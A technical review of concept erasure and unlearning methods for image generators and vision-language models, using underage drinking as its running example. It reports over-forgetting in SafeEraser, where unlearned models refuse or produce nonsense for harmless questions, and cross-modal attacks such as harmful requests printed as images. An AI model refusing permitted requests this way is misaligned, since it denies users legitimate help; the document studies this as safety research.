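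When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.4, compared with 5.7 for AdaVD, 33 for SPM and 118 for MACE. FID here measures how far Mickey's pictures drifted from the original model's. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.5 to 19.4, slightly further than with AdaVD. Erasing Snoopy and Mickey together worked less well. Mickey's CLIP score fell from 26.6 to only 22.6, whereas AdaVD lowered it to 19.9.

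If an editor used this formula with "child drinking wine" as the target and "child" and "wine" among the concepts to keep, $d$ would point mainly towards whatever the phrase adds to its parts. But the method works badly when the kept concepts are too close to the target, and the concepts to protect when erasing a combination are all close to it. When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee while protecting concepts related to him, his CLIP score ended at 22.9 instead of 17.2. With very strong protection, it stayed near 30, almost as high as before editing.

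### Can an editor erase more concepts instead?

An editor who can't target underage drinking directly could cover it by erasing wine, beer, cocktails and every other alcoholic drink. Some evidence suggests that collateral damage grows as such a list gets longer. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) reports that erasing 20 objects instead of 10 lowered MACE's accuracy in the object domain from 92.9% to 79.9%. Erasing celebrities could also damage object concepts, although the two have little in common.

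Upman and colleagues' comparison shows the same tendency in milder form. As the number of erased characters rose from one to three, FID for Pikachu, which was not one of them, went from 30 to 51 with Concept Ablation and from 24 to 40 with SPM. It rose only from 4.7 to 6.9 with covariance-aware erasure, so a careful method can keep this damage small, at least for three targets.

Erasing more words doesn't always do more damage. Amara and colleagues found that erasing a concept together with its synonyms distorted images of neighbouring concepts less than erasing it alone, raising the quality score from 71.9% to 78.3%. Adding unrelated concepts instead gave 71.4%, about the same as erasing one concept. An editor may therefore be able to erase "vino" along with "wine" without doing more damage to neighbouring concepts. But covering the whole theme also requires erasing "beer" and "cocktail",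 which are different concepts.

ACE is the strongest evidence that thorough erasure doesn't have to do serious damage. Besides ACE's results in the table, *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) found in a separate test that ACE removed over 93% of explicit content. However, its score for positions fell by 31.2%, and images from the rewritten prompts became noticeably worse. A developer who wanted to remove nudity might reasonably accept those losses.

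ACE's success with nudity doesn't make it suitable for erasing alcoholic drinks, which appear in many acceptable scenes. If a developer used even a flawless version of ACE to erase them all, the model could no longer generate pictures of adults drinking wine. Better methods can reduce collateral damage almost to nothing, but they can't recover those pictures, because the pictures contain what the developer asked to remove.

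To keep acceptable scenes with wine, an editor has to specify them. In FADE, one could do this by replacing its five neighbours with scenes such as an adult drinking wine and a child drinking juice. The erasing loss would then move the unsafe scene towards these harmless ones, which is roughly what the editor wants. Thakral and colleagues haven't tried this, as they only targeted single concepts.

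## Does unlearning image-text pairs solve the problem?

An image-text pair seems a better target than a single word for someone editing a model to remove only underage drinking. A captioned photograph of a child drinking wine contains all three concepts and the relation between them. Pair-level unlearning trains a multimodal model to stop associating such a photograph with its caption, while keeping the model's other associations. The main methods are for encoders such as CLIP and vision-language models, not image generators.

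### Separating a picture from its caption

Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, give the general form of the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; F_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, F_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $D_f$ contains the pairs to forget, $D_r$ contains the pairs to keep, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the second term. The methods differ mainly in how they define the two terms.

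According to Anilkumar and colleagues, MultiDelete aims to decouple the chosen pairs while preserving the quality of each modality on its own and the alignment between pictures and texts in the retained data. In the running example, the model should treat the photograph and its caption as unrelated, but still encode the photograph well enough to recognise a kitchen, encode the caption as an ordinary sentence, and match other photographs to their captions.

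CLIPErase applies a similar idea to encoders like CLIP. Its forgetting term reduces the similarity of the targeted pairs, its retention term reinforces the similarity of safe pairs, and its consistency term keeps the new embeddings close to the original ones. One simple way to write such an objective is

$$L = \sum_{(i,t)\in D_f} s_\theta(i,t) \;-\; \lambda_1 \sum_{(i,t)\in D_r} s_\theta(i,t) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_{x} \lVert e_\theta(x) - e_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

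where $s_\theta(i,t)$ is the cosine similarity of picture $i$ and text $t$, $e_\theta(x)$ is the vector for a picture or text $x$, and $\theta_0$ are the original weights. The last sum matters because people use CLIP to sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it on specifically. That ability depends on the whole arrangement of vectors, so even small shifts can damage it.

Single Image Unlearning needs the least data. It aims to make a vision-language model forget a visual concept, such as a particular person, from one training image. Sarwar and colleagues describe the setting as a forget set with a single pair, $D_f = \{(I_f, T_f)\}$. They also describe a common type of forgetting term for vision-language models, which penalises the similarity $S_\theta$ between a picture $x$ and a prompt $c_f$ for the unwanted concept only while it is above a threshold $m$:

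$$\max\left(0,\; S_\theta(x, c_f) - m\right)$$

If the similarity is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. Once the similarity falls to 0.1, the penalty is zero and the term stops changing the model.

Unlearning an image-text pair suits a face, because one portrait and a name identify the person fairly well. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFEERASER* that unlearning for privacy usually targets something with a short name, whereas harmful knowledge typically takes a sentence or a passage to express. One photograph of a child drinking wine identifies its target much less clearly, because it also shows a table, a glass and perhaps a red jumper, and the model cannot determine from the photograph which of these the editor objects to.

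### What a pair leaves open

Suppose, as a simplification, that the similarity between the photograph and its caption is the sum of three matches: 0.12 for the child, 0.12 for the wine and 0.06 for the drinking, or 0.30 in total. To lower it to 0.06, training could remove the matches for "child" and "wine", shrink all three matches to a fifth of their size, or learn a change that applies only when the child, the wine and the drinking occur together. The forgetting term scores all three solutions the same, but only the last removes just the combination.

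The retain set could rule out the bad solutions only if it contained adults with wine and children with other drinks. A random sample of ordinary captioned photographs would contain few of either. When Anilkumar and colleagues trained CLIP only to push an unwanted relation's pictures and captions apart, forgetting was strong, but the training damaged harmless content more than when the objective also included terms to protect it.

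Pair-level unlearning can also change too little. Sarwar and colleagues express the gold standard, retraining without the forget set, as a bound on probabilities:

$$p_{\text{retrain}}(R) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, p_{\text{unlearn}}(R) + \delta$$

Here $R$ is any set of possible weights and predictions, and $p_{\text{retrain}}(R)$ and $p_{\text{unlearn}}(R)$ are the probabilities that retraining and unlearning produce a model in $R$. The bound must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two procedures give the same distribution of models.

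Let $D_f$ be one photograph of a child drinking wine, with its caption. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of pairs, so retraining it without this one would make almost no difference. An unlearning method that perfectly matched the retrained model would therefore leave the unsafe association in place. This is the right result if the child's parents asked a company to delete the photograph, but not if the goal is to remove the theme.

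An editor could add many more pairs to the forget set, but combining the 294 phrases from Nie and colleagues' word lists with only 100 photographs would make 29,400 pairs and still not cover the whole theme.

### Forgetting the question instead of the pairing

Chen and colleagues tested what a vision-language model learns from unlearning image-text pairs. Their benchmark, SafeEraser, has 2,400 harmful images, 600 harmless ones, and 28,800 question-answer pairs split evenly into three sets. The harmful images cover illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sex and privacy.

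The forget set pairs harmful pictures with questions and the harmful answers that the model originally gave. Many of the questions are dangerous only because of the picture. For example, asking for the steps of the activity shown would be harmless if the picture showed somebody baking bread. The retain set contains harmless questions about the same pictures and topics, such as what a person is wearing.

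The researchers applied four standard methods to the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. The ordinary training loss on a set $D$, written $L(D)$, is low when the model reproduces the answers in $D$.

- Gradient ascent increases $L(D_f)$, so the harmful answers become unlikely. It uses no retain set.
- Gradient difference minimises $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$, which adds ordinary training on the retain set.
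- KL minimisation also increases $L(D_f)$, but keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.
- Preference optimisation minimises $L(D_{\text{refusal}}) + L(D_r)$. $D_{\text{refusal}}$ has the forget set's pictures and questions, but a polite refusal replaces each harmful answer.

The table shows the results for the smaller version. "Harmful answers" is the percentage on pictures and questions held back from training. "Retained answers" is GPT-4o's score out of 100 for questions like those in the retain set, and "Benchmarks" is the average score on ordinary tests of vision-language models. The last two columns give the failure rate when a forget-set question came with a harmless picture, first without and then with an extra loss called Prompt Decouple.

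| Method | Harmful answers | Retained answers | Benchmarks | Failures, harmless picture | Failures with Prompt Decouple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.5 | – | 64.4 | 0.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 | 28.5 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 85.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 | 28.0 |
| KL minimisation | 1.2 | 78.6 | 37.7 | 100.0 | 28.9 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 85.4 | 63.7 | 100.0 | 30.3 |

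All four methods nearly eliminated harmful answers. But none of the edited models gave a usable answer to any forget-set question, even when the picture was harmless. The larger version's failure rates were between 98.6% and 100%. Chen and colleagues call this over-forgetting.

The failure rate's name, "Safe Answer Refusal Rate", is slightly misleading, because a rate of 100% doesn't mean that a model refused every question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was normal and meaningful, and was instructed to count both refusals and nonsense, such as one word repeated over and over, as failures. The instructions don't mention empty answers, but one of the examples of failure has no visible response. With harmful pictures, only preference optimisation produced refusals. The other three methods produced meaningless text, and probably did the same with harmless pictures.

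Gradient ascent is the least informative case because it left the model unable to answer anything. The best evidence comes from preference optimisation. The model trained this way still answered retained questions well and scored almost as high as the original on ordinary benchmarks, so it was not generally broken, but it had learned to refuse particular questions whatever the picture showed.

The reason is in the training data. The model had to use the question, because harmful pictures came with both forget-set questions and harmless ones. But forget-set questions came only with harmful pictures, so the model could get every training example right without using the picture. The forget-set questions were probably easy to recognise, since people had written a few for each category and GPT-4o had rephrased them.

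A model that rejects a whole type of question will also reject unseen harmful pairs of that type. The low rate of harmful answers on unseen pairs, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that unlearning generalised well, could therefore reflect blanket rejection.

An editor could easily make the same mistake with underage drinking. Suppose the forget set pairs photos of children drinking wine with questions about what the person is drinking. The model might then refuse to say what anyone is drinking, including an adult with a cup of coffee.

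### Adding the missing pictures

Prompt Decouple loss supplies the examples that were missing. Chen and colleagues chose safe keywords corresponding to the harmful ones, collected harmless pictures for them, and combined these with questions from the forget set. The original model's responses served as the correct answers. With gradient difference, the total loss becomes

$$L = -\alpha\, L(D_f) + \beta\, L(D_r) + \gamma\, L(D_{\text{PD}})$$

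where $D_{\text{PD}}$ is the new set. To get the last term right, the model has to answer a question about a harmless picture that it should not answer about a harmful one.

The failure rate fell from 100% to 28.0–30.3% in the smaller model and 27.3–32.3% in the larger one. Harmful answers stayed below 4% on average. The extra loss also restored some of the lost general performance, raising the benchmark average from 26.1 to 50.7 for gradient difference and from 37.7 to 58.3 for KL minimisation. Chen and colleagues report a 79.5% reduction in failures, but their table shows drops of 66 to 73 percentage points.

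Of the three weight settings tested, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.75$ worked best. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = \gamma = 0.25$, the failure rate went back to 100%.

Prompt Decouple mostly restored performance on the kinds of input it had examples of. Combined with gradient ascent, which has no retain set, it produced a model that answered more than 70% of forget-set questions about harmless pictures but scored only 2 out of 100 on retained questions. If the unsafe combination is a child drinking wine, this suggests that keeping adults with wine in the retain set would not automatically preserve the model's answers about children with juice.

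The remaining failures varied widely by category. In the smaller model, about 60% of privacy questions still failed with all four methods, compared with 2% to 10% of questions in the sex category. Four such different methods are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so the failures probably depend more on the questions than on the method. Some privacy questions ask about filming people secretly, which is harmful whatever the picture shows. Refusing is therefore correct, but the metric counts it as a failure, so the true rate of over-forgetting may be lower than 28%.

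The test may, however, be too easy in another respect. A model can more easily tell a harmless picture from a harmful one when they differ in many ways. It would be harder if they differed in only one part, such as an adult instead of a child at the same table with the same glass. SafeEraser's harmful pictures also tend to show something objectionable by themselves, such as a weapon, so most of its pairs don't combine two harmless parts.

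### When the picture and the text are both harmless

Hateful Memes, a dataset that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2020, contains the kind of close comparison that SafeEraser lacks. For many of its hateful memes, the researchers added benign counterparts by replacing the picture or the caption. A classifier that uses only the caption must give the same label to two memes that differ only in their picture, so it gets one of them wrong. The same happens to a classifier that uses only the picture when the caption is replaced. In memes with a crossed pattern, like that of the two dinner guests with allergies, even a classifier that adds separate scores for picture and text fails.

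These counterparts would make a good retain set. For each hateful meme in the forget set, the retain set would include the same picture with a harmless caption and the same caption on a harmless picture. SafeEraser has something like both, but only with the Prompt Decouple set added.

The SIUO benchmark focuses on cases where neither the image nor the text is harmful by itself. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced it after classifying eight earlier safety benchmarks, all of which used harmful text, harmful images or both. An example in SIUO's style would be a photograph of a glass of wine with the question "How can I get my eight-year-old to finish this?" The photograph is harmless, and the question would be too if the photograph showed a plate of peas. A model has to combine the two to recognize that it should advise against giving the child the wine.

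SIUO has 269 cases across nine areas, including self-harm, dangerous behaviour and privacy. People wrote 167 of them, either by imagining a risky situation and finding a suitable picture or by starting from an everyday picture and writing text that made it risky. Microsoft's safety filter rated about 95% of the inputs as safe and Google's about 96%, which suggests that most of the individual parts are harmless.

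The other 102 cases illustrate how hard such combinations are to find. From 2,000 pictures, GPT-4o generated 1,019 questions meant to be harmless alone but unsafe with their picture. An automatic check removed those that were unsafe even without the picture, and human reviewers kept 102 of the remaining 964, or about one for every 20 of the original pictures. Collecting thousands of such pairs for a forget set would therefore take a great deal of work.

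The researchers tested 15 vision-language models on the human-written cases. GPT-4V did best, responding safely in 53.3% of cases, and the median for the other models was 23.65%. Thirteen of the 15 scored below 50%. Models that did badly on cases that mainly required combining picture and text also did badly on cases that required more knowledge or reasoning. All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

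A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so the benchmark also measures whether a response is useful. With GPT-4V as the judge, GPT-4o's answers were useful in 95.8% of cases and safe in 50.9%, but both in only 46.7%. GPT-4V itself often refused without offering advice. In the wine example, a good answer would explain why the child shouldn't drink it, which requires the model to recognise the combination. Unlearning that stopped a model from connecting children with wine could make its answer worse.

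SIUO tests models as their developers released them, not after unlearning, so it doesn't show how well pair-level methods handle such cases. SafeEraser's results suggest how these methods could fail. A forget set might pair the photograph of wine with the question about the eight-year-old. If the retain set contained neither the photograph with other questions nor the question with other photographs, the model could satisfy the training objective by refusing whenever either one appeared.

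### Unlearning through one modality

Some researchers have asked whether one needs pairs at all. If a model unlearns a harmful request as text, it might also stop answering when the same request arrives as a picture. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested this in both directions on three vision-language models. Their unlearning loss lowers the probability of the harmful answer, raises the probability of a refusal, and keeps the model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to the original ones:

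$$L = -0.5\, L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_h) + L_{\text{CE}}(x_h, y_r) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, p_\theta;\, x_n)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $x_h$ is a harmful input, $y_h$ is the harmful answer, $y_r$ is a refusal, and $x_n$ is an ordinary input. $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the predictions of the original and edited models, respectively.

First, they unlearned 1,500 harmful text examples and tested the models on FigStep, a benchmark of harmful requests printed as pictures. LlamaGuard, an automatic safety classifier, judged fewer than 0.5% of the responses harmful in every model. But when the researchers tried 90 printed requests of their own, in 11 styles that included role play and other languages, many more drew harmful responses.

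They also tested the opposite direction by unlearning 1,500 attacks that combined images and text, then asking 72 text-only questions on 12 of the same topics. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded after unlearning, as classified by LlamaGuard and by a cruder measure that counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | Printed requests, LlamaGuard | Printed requests, no refusal phrase | Text requests, LlamaGuard | Text requests, no refusal phrase |
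|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16.3 | 69.2 | 13.9 | 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 19.2 | 57.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| IDEFICS | 39.4 | 64.4 | 9.7 | 31.9 |

The true rates probably lie somewhere between the two measures. The first counts every response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense. The second, LlamaGuard, overlooked 49% of the responses that three people labelled unsafe in a sample, and 74% of those from unlearned models. Balaji and colleagues say that printed requests bring back most of the forgotten behaviour, but this holds only under the first measure.

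They attribute the differences between models to how each one joins pictures to text. InstructBLIP, where forgetting carried over best, compresses every picture into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. LLaVA simply places its picture vectors beside the words. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because there is only one model for each design.

Changing only the vision encoder, or only the layers that join it to the language model, had no effect on text requests; only changes to the language model carried over to them. In LLaVA, unlearning from text stopped the model from acting on FigStep's requests but barely altered its internal representations of harmful pictures. Their similarity to the originals was 0.95, where 1 means no change. The model apparently still represented the same content but had learned to respond differently. This fits with SafeEraser, where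 unlearning mostly changed the response to a type of question.

The researchers also propose a remedy, CrossInf, which estimates how strongly unlearning in each small group of weights would affect a few test inputs in the other modality, then trains only the most influential groups. LlamaGuard's figures for text requests fell to 1.4% for LLaVA and zero for the other two models, and its figures for printed requests fell to zero for all three. The results were weaker on the cruder measure, the share of responses without a refusal phrase. Balaji and colleagues settled on training 50% of the groups in LLaVA and 30% in the others, but for printed requests they highlight whichever percentage worked best for each model. With the percentages they had settled on, responses without a refusal phrase fell from 69.2% to 62.5% for LLaVA and from 64.4% to 22.1% for IDEFICS, but rose from 57.7% to 63.5%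 for InstructBLIP.

These experiments provide little evidence about combinations, because in most of the harmful inputs the text or the picture is harmful on its own. A harmful request is still harmful when printed as a picture, so *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* classifies FigStep's images as unsafe. The 72 text questions contain no picture. Even if forgetting carries over from text to pictures, a model may not be able to forget something that neither the text nor the picture contains on its own.

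Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing combinations in *Words Before Pixels*. They prepared each training example in three forms: the picture with a generic prompt or none, a caption of the picture with the original question, and the original picture with the original question. Then they made LLaVA unlearn different mixtures of these forms. They counted how often the edited model refused or gave an irrelevant answer on VLGuard, a safety benchmark with safe and unsafe requests. Ideally, the model would do this for all unsafe requests and no safe ones.

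| Examples in the forget set | Unsafe requests (%) | Safe requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 10.6 |
| 341 pictures | 35.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 pairs | 35.3 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 texts | 58.8 | 26.0 |
| 500 pairs and 500 texts | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| 500 pairs and 1,000 texts | 97.5 | 35.1 |

With 1,000 examples each, unlearning texts worked considerably better than unlearning pairs. The last mixture worked far better than either, but it had more examples, and the edited model also failed on over a third of safe requests. The usual form of pair unlearning was among the weakest options, even though it was the only one that kept the original picture and question together in every example.

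Yao and colleagues then developed ModRoute, which chooses the form for each example separately. It measures how strongly the loss depends on the picture, using the average size of the gradient over the picture's values $v_{i,k}$:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{|v_i|}\sum_{k} \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_{i,k}}\right|$$

ModRoute converts the examples with the highest $G_i$ to text and keeps the rest as pairs, to avoid large changes to how the model processes pictures. With half the examples as text, the model refused or deflected 97.6% of unsafe requests, but also 30.5% of safe ones, almost three times as many as the original model. On a combined score for forgetting and usefulness, ModRoute reached 0.847, slightly above the best random selection, which reached 0.826 with three quarters of the examples as text.

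In the text form, a caption replaces the picture, so both halves of the combination are still there. For the photograph of wine and the question about the eight-year-old, the model would read a description of a glass of wine followed by the same question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that half of a combination is enough to unlearn the whole, but it does support the idea that words can often replace images. That is useful for underage drinking, which is easy to describe, and the contrasting examples with adults and juice would take less work to write. Yao and colleagues limit their findings mainly to targets that language can express easily.

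They also ran the experiment on COVID memes, whose harmfulness often depends on the picture and text together. These memes are the closest either study comes to true combinations, although the results don't separate memes with two harmless parts from those with a harmful caption. The researchers first trained LLaVA to classify memes as not harmful, somewhat harmful or very harmful, then made it unlearn some of them. After unlearning 250 pairs, it still classified 81.0% of the forgotten memes correctly. After unlearning 250 examples in each of the three forms, it classified 0.7% correctly, while its accuracy on retained memes was 70.2%.

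If the model had simply forgotten, one would expect it to guess at random among the three answers and be right about a third of the time. Its accuracy was 0.7%, so it must either give answers outside the three categories or still recognise enough about the memes to avoid the correct one. In either case, it could no longer help a moderator find them.

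## How does combination erasing work?

Combination erasing removes a model's ability to depict a combination of concepts while keeping its ability to depict the individual concepts. Nie and colleagues, who say they were the first to formulate the task, define it in terms of themes. An editor picks a theme, such as underage drinking, and changes the generator's weights from $\theta$ to $\hat{\theta}$. The new model should be much less likely to generate images of that theme and nearly as good as the old one at generating images of every other theme.

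An adult drinking wine and a child drinking juice belong to other themes, so the definition protects them, as it does a child alone or a glass alone. The definition doesn't quantify "much less likely" or "nearly as good", and the researchers' training procedure doesn't enforce everything it requires.

That procedure is CoGFD, short for Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling. A language model expands one combination into a list of related ones. Fine-tuning then moves the generator away from its old response to these combinations while preserving its response to the separate concepts.

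### From one phrase to a theme

The editor starts with a phrase such as "kids drink wine". Two agents, both running on GPT-4, turn it into a graph whose entries are concepts and combinations, all written as text. Three relations connect the entries:

- Conjunction (∧) links a combination to its parts.
- Equivalence (≡) links an entry to another with the same meaning.
- Inclusion (⊑) links an entry to more specific ones.

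One agent, the Generator, receives a phrase and its theme and answers five questions. It identifies the concepts that make up the phrase, the combinations the phrase includes, and the combination closest to it in meaning, given the theme. For each separate concept, it also lists the included terms and the equivalent terms. The other agent, the Reviewer, checks the answers and sends back corrections until it finds no more errors.

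For "kids drink wine", the conjunction consists of "kid", "drink" and "wine". The other two relations look like this after review:

| Entry | Equivalent | Included |
|---|---|---|
| kids drink wine | children consume wine | child consumes alcohol; youth drinks alcoholic beverages; minor imbibes wine; juvenile consumes alcoholic drink |
| kid | child | infant, toddler, preschooler, school-age child, adolescent |
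| drink | consume | consume liquid, sip, imbibe, gulp |
| wine | alcohol | alcoholic beverage, red wine, white wine, rosé, sparkling wine |

The Reviewer caught a mistake in the Generator's first answer, which listed "youth drinks beverage" where the table has "youth drinks alcoholic beverages". A beverage can be milk or juice, so training on the original entry would have pushed the image generator away from harmless pictures of young people drinking.

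The corrected graph still has relations that violate its rules. It lists "alcoholic beverage" as a kind of wine, when wine is a kind of alcoholic beverage, and "child consumes alcohol" as a more specific case of "kids drink wine", when it is broader.

In the second case the error is useful. Strictly more specific versions of "kids drink wine" are phrases such as "toddler sips rosé", and none of them would cover beer. The graph includes beer only because GPT-4 generated a phrase on the same theme instead of a strictly more specific one. The three relations are therefore better understood as a way to prompt a language model for related phrases than as a logic that guarantees coverage of a theme.

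The agents also don't divide every combination in the same way. In the drinking example, the action is a separate concept. For "children work in a factory", they found just two parts, "child" and "factory worker", so the action is included in a noun. The parts they choose determine what the training will protect.

Nie and colleagues observe that language models are unstable at generating graphs and get worse as the graph grows, so CoGFD builds the graph in pieces. After each piece, the program picks a random combination from those found so far and prompts the agents to expand it. For harmful themes, the researchers set the number of iterations to 2. Followed literally, the published algorithm would then run three rounds, because it counts down to zero and runs once more.

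The paper doesn't give the size of the finished graph. If each round added five new combinations, as the first one did here, the list would have 16 entries. The word lists for "kid", "drink" and "wine" can form 294 phrases, but the training algorithm only draws combinations that are entries in the graph. CoGFD therefore trains on a small sample of the phrases that express the theme and relies on the generator to treat similar phrases alike.

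A dictionary could replace some of GPT-4's guesses. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* introduces HGSS, a method that erases single concepts without training and looks up related terms in WordNet. The lookup distinguishes a target's parents from its descendants, which GPT-4 failed to do for wine. It also ignores very general parents such as "object", which would otherwise link "car" to "apple". If the target is "mammal", the lookup marks "poodle" for erasure but not "baseball bat", even though "bat" can also mean a mammal.

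On a benchmark score for how often a more specific version of the target escapes erasure, HGSS averaged 10.02, down from 29.54 for the method it builds on. WordNet can supply "toddler" for "child", but it contains words rather than scenes. It has no entry for underage drinking, so something else would still have to find the combinations.

### Moving the whole and holding the parts

Fine-tuning compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. For a prompt $p$, let $\Delta_t(p)$ be the size of the gap between the two copies' noise predictions at timestep $t$. CoGFD adds up these gaps over the early part of generation, when the image is still mostly noise:

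$$D(p) = \sum_{t \in [T-\tau,\,T]} \Delta_t(p)$$

Here $T$ is 1,000, the noisiest timestep, and $\tau$ sets how many timesteps count. With $\tau = 250$, the sum runs from 750 to 1,000. $D(p)$ is the drift, meaning how far the model's response to the prompt has moved from the original. For a combination $m$ with parts $c_1, \dots, c_k$, the loss is

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\,D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k)}$$

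The first term of the loss shrinks as the response to "kids drink wine" differs more from the original, and the second grows if the responses to "kid", "drink" or "wine" change at all. The program repeatedly draws random combinations from the graph, looks up their parts, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. They don't work through an example, but some invented numbers show how strict this setting is. Before training, every drift is zero and the loss is $0.1 + 0.9 = 1$. Suppose the combination drifts by 2 and the parts by 0.05 in total. Then

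$$L = 0.1\,e^{-2} + 0.9\,e^{0.05} \approx 0.014 + 0.946 = 0.96$$

which is an improvement. If the parts drift by 0.10 instead, the loss is about 1.01, and the model would have done better not to change. Even if the combination drifted infinitely far, the loss could stay below 1 only while

$$D(c_1) + \dots + D(c_k) < \ln\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.105$$

All the parts share this allowance. A dog in Van Gogh's style has two parts, which could each drift by about 0.053, while the three parts of "kids drink wine" could each drift by only 0.035. How strict this limit is depends on how the program measures drift. A latent contains thousands of numbers, so summing the differences gives a much larger drift than averaging them.

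Early in training, a change also lowers the loss if it moves the combination more than nine times as far as the parts. Once the combination has drifted by 2 and the parts by 0.05, a change has to move the combination about 70 times as far. Erasure is therefore strongest at the start, and changes to the parts are more tightly limited as training goes on.

This cap on the reward is a sensible safeguard because plain gradient ascent rewards a model without limit for getting worse at the target. In the SafeEraser experiments, gradient ascent left a vision-language model unable to answer anything. In CoGFD, even unlimited drift can lower the loss by only 0.1, so damaging the individual concepts to move the combination further is never worthwhile.

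The two copies are identical at the start, so the gradient of the drift is either zero or undefined, depending on how the program measures the gap between them. Gradient descent has no direction to follow until something, such as random noise or a rounding error, separates the copies slightly. The paper doesn't mention this initial separation.

CoGFD also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. Concept Ablation would replace a child drinking wine with a chosen alternative, such as a child alone, but CoGFD only requires the model's response to differ from its earlier one. The model may draw the child without the wine, the wine without the child, or something else entirely. An editor who wants a particular result would have to add another term to the loss.

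Nie and colleagues fine-tune only the cross-attention layers. It is hard to separate a child drinking wine from an adult drinking wine by changing only the keys and values in these layers, because such a change acts on one word vector at a time. But the layers also contain queries, which come from regions of the unfinished picture. By changing queries and keys together, training could in principle make a region where a child is forming give less weight to "wine" without doing the same to a region with an adult. The loss doesn't target this effect directly, and Nie and colleagues don't examine the attention maps to see whether it occurs.

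### Which parts of the method matter?

To test the graph, Nie and colleagues removed one relation at a time and repeated the training on combinations from UnlearnCanvas, the grid of objects and painting styles. The table gives the average CLIP scores for the erased combinations, which should fall, and for their separate concepts, which should not.

| Version | Combination | Separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
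| Original model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| All three relations | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| Without conjunction | 20.77 | 25.02 |
| Without equivalence | 27.72 | 28.10 |
| Without inclusion | 24.61 | 27.91 |

Removing conjunction gives the clearest result. CoGFD then cannot split a combination into the parts it should protect, and the score for the separate concepts falls by 6.4 points instead of 1.7. The combination's score falls slightly further than with the full method. Much the same happens when an editor enters a combination into a single-concept method. This is good evidence that the protective term helps preserve the separate concepts.

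Without equivalence, the combination's score falls only about half as far as with the full graph. Without inclusion, erasure weakens less, and the 2.23-point difference from the full method may be due to chance, since the reported spread is 3.64 points. Removing either relation also does more damage to the separate concepts. Nie and colleagues explain that the graph then supplies fewer related combinations to erase and fewer individual concepts to preserve.

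These tests give little evidence of how well the graph covers a theme, which is its main purpose. A cat in sketch style can be reworded in a few ways, but underage drinking has far more variety because the person, the drink and the setting can all change. A more direct test would remove each relation and then have people judge images from the 99 unseen prompts for a harmful theme.

The researchers also varied the timesteps that count towards the drift. Generation runs from 1,000 down to 0, so the highest numbers come first.

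| Timesteps | Combination | Separate concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0 to 250 | 30.97 | 30.24 |
| 250 to 500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500 to 750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750 to 1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 900 to 1,000 | 24.03 | 30.19 |
| 990 to 1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Only training on the first quarter of the process removes much of the combination. The separate concepts lose between 1.2 and 1.7 points whichever steps the editor chooses, so training on the early steps erases far more of the combination for about the same damage. Training on just the noisiest 1% of timesteps works almost as well as training on the whole first quarter, and the differences between the last three rows are within the spread of the results.

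Nie and colleagues explain this by noting that a generator forms an image's main structure early and its details late, so the early steps are the time to stop two concepts from appearing together. For a similar reason, HGSS adjusts the prompt's vectors only during the first 60% of the steps, while the layout is still forming. MACE instead trains mostly on late steps.

Part of the effect may come from arithmetic instead. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is a mixture of the finished image $x_0$ and noise:

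$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 0 early in generation and close to 1 at the end. Solving for $x_0$ shows that a change of size $\delta$ in the predicted noise changes the implied finished image by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\delta$$

The factor is about 10 when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.01 and about 0.1 when it is 0.99, so the same drift changes the implied picture roughly a hundred times as much at the noisy end. CoGFD's loss still weights the two drifts equally. Training on late steps with a larger $\alpha$ might close some of the gap, but Nie and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.1, so their ablation can't separate the two explanations. An editor who only wants to use the method can start with the early steps in either case.

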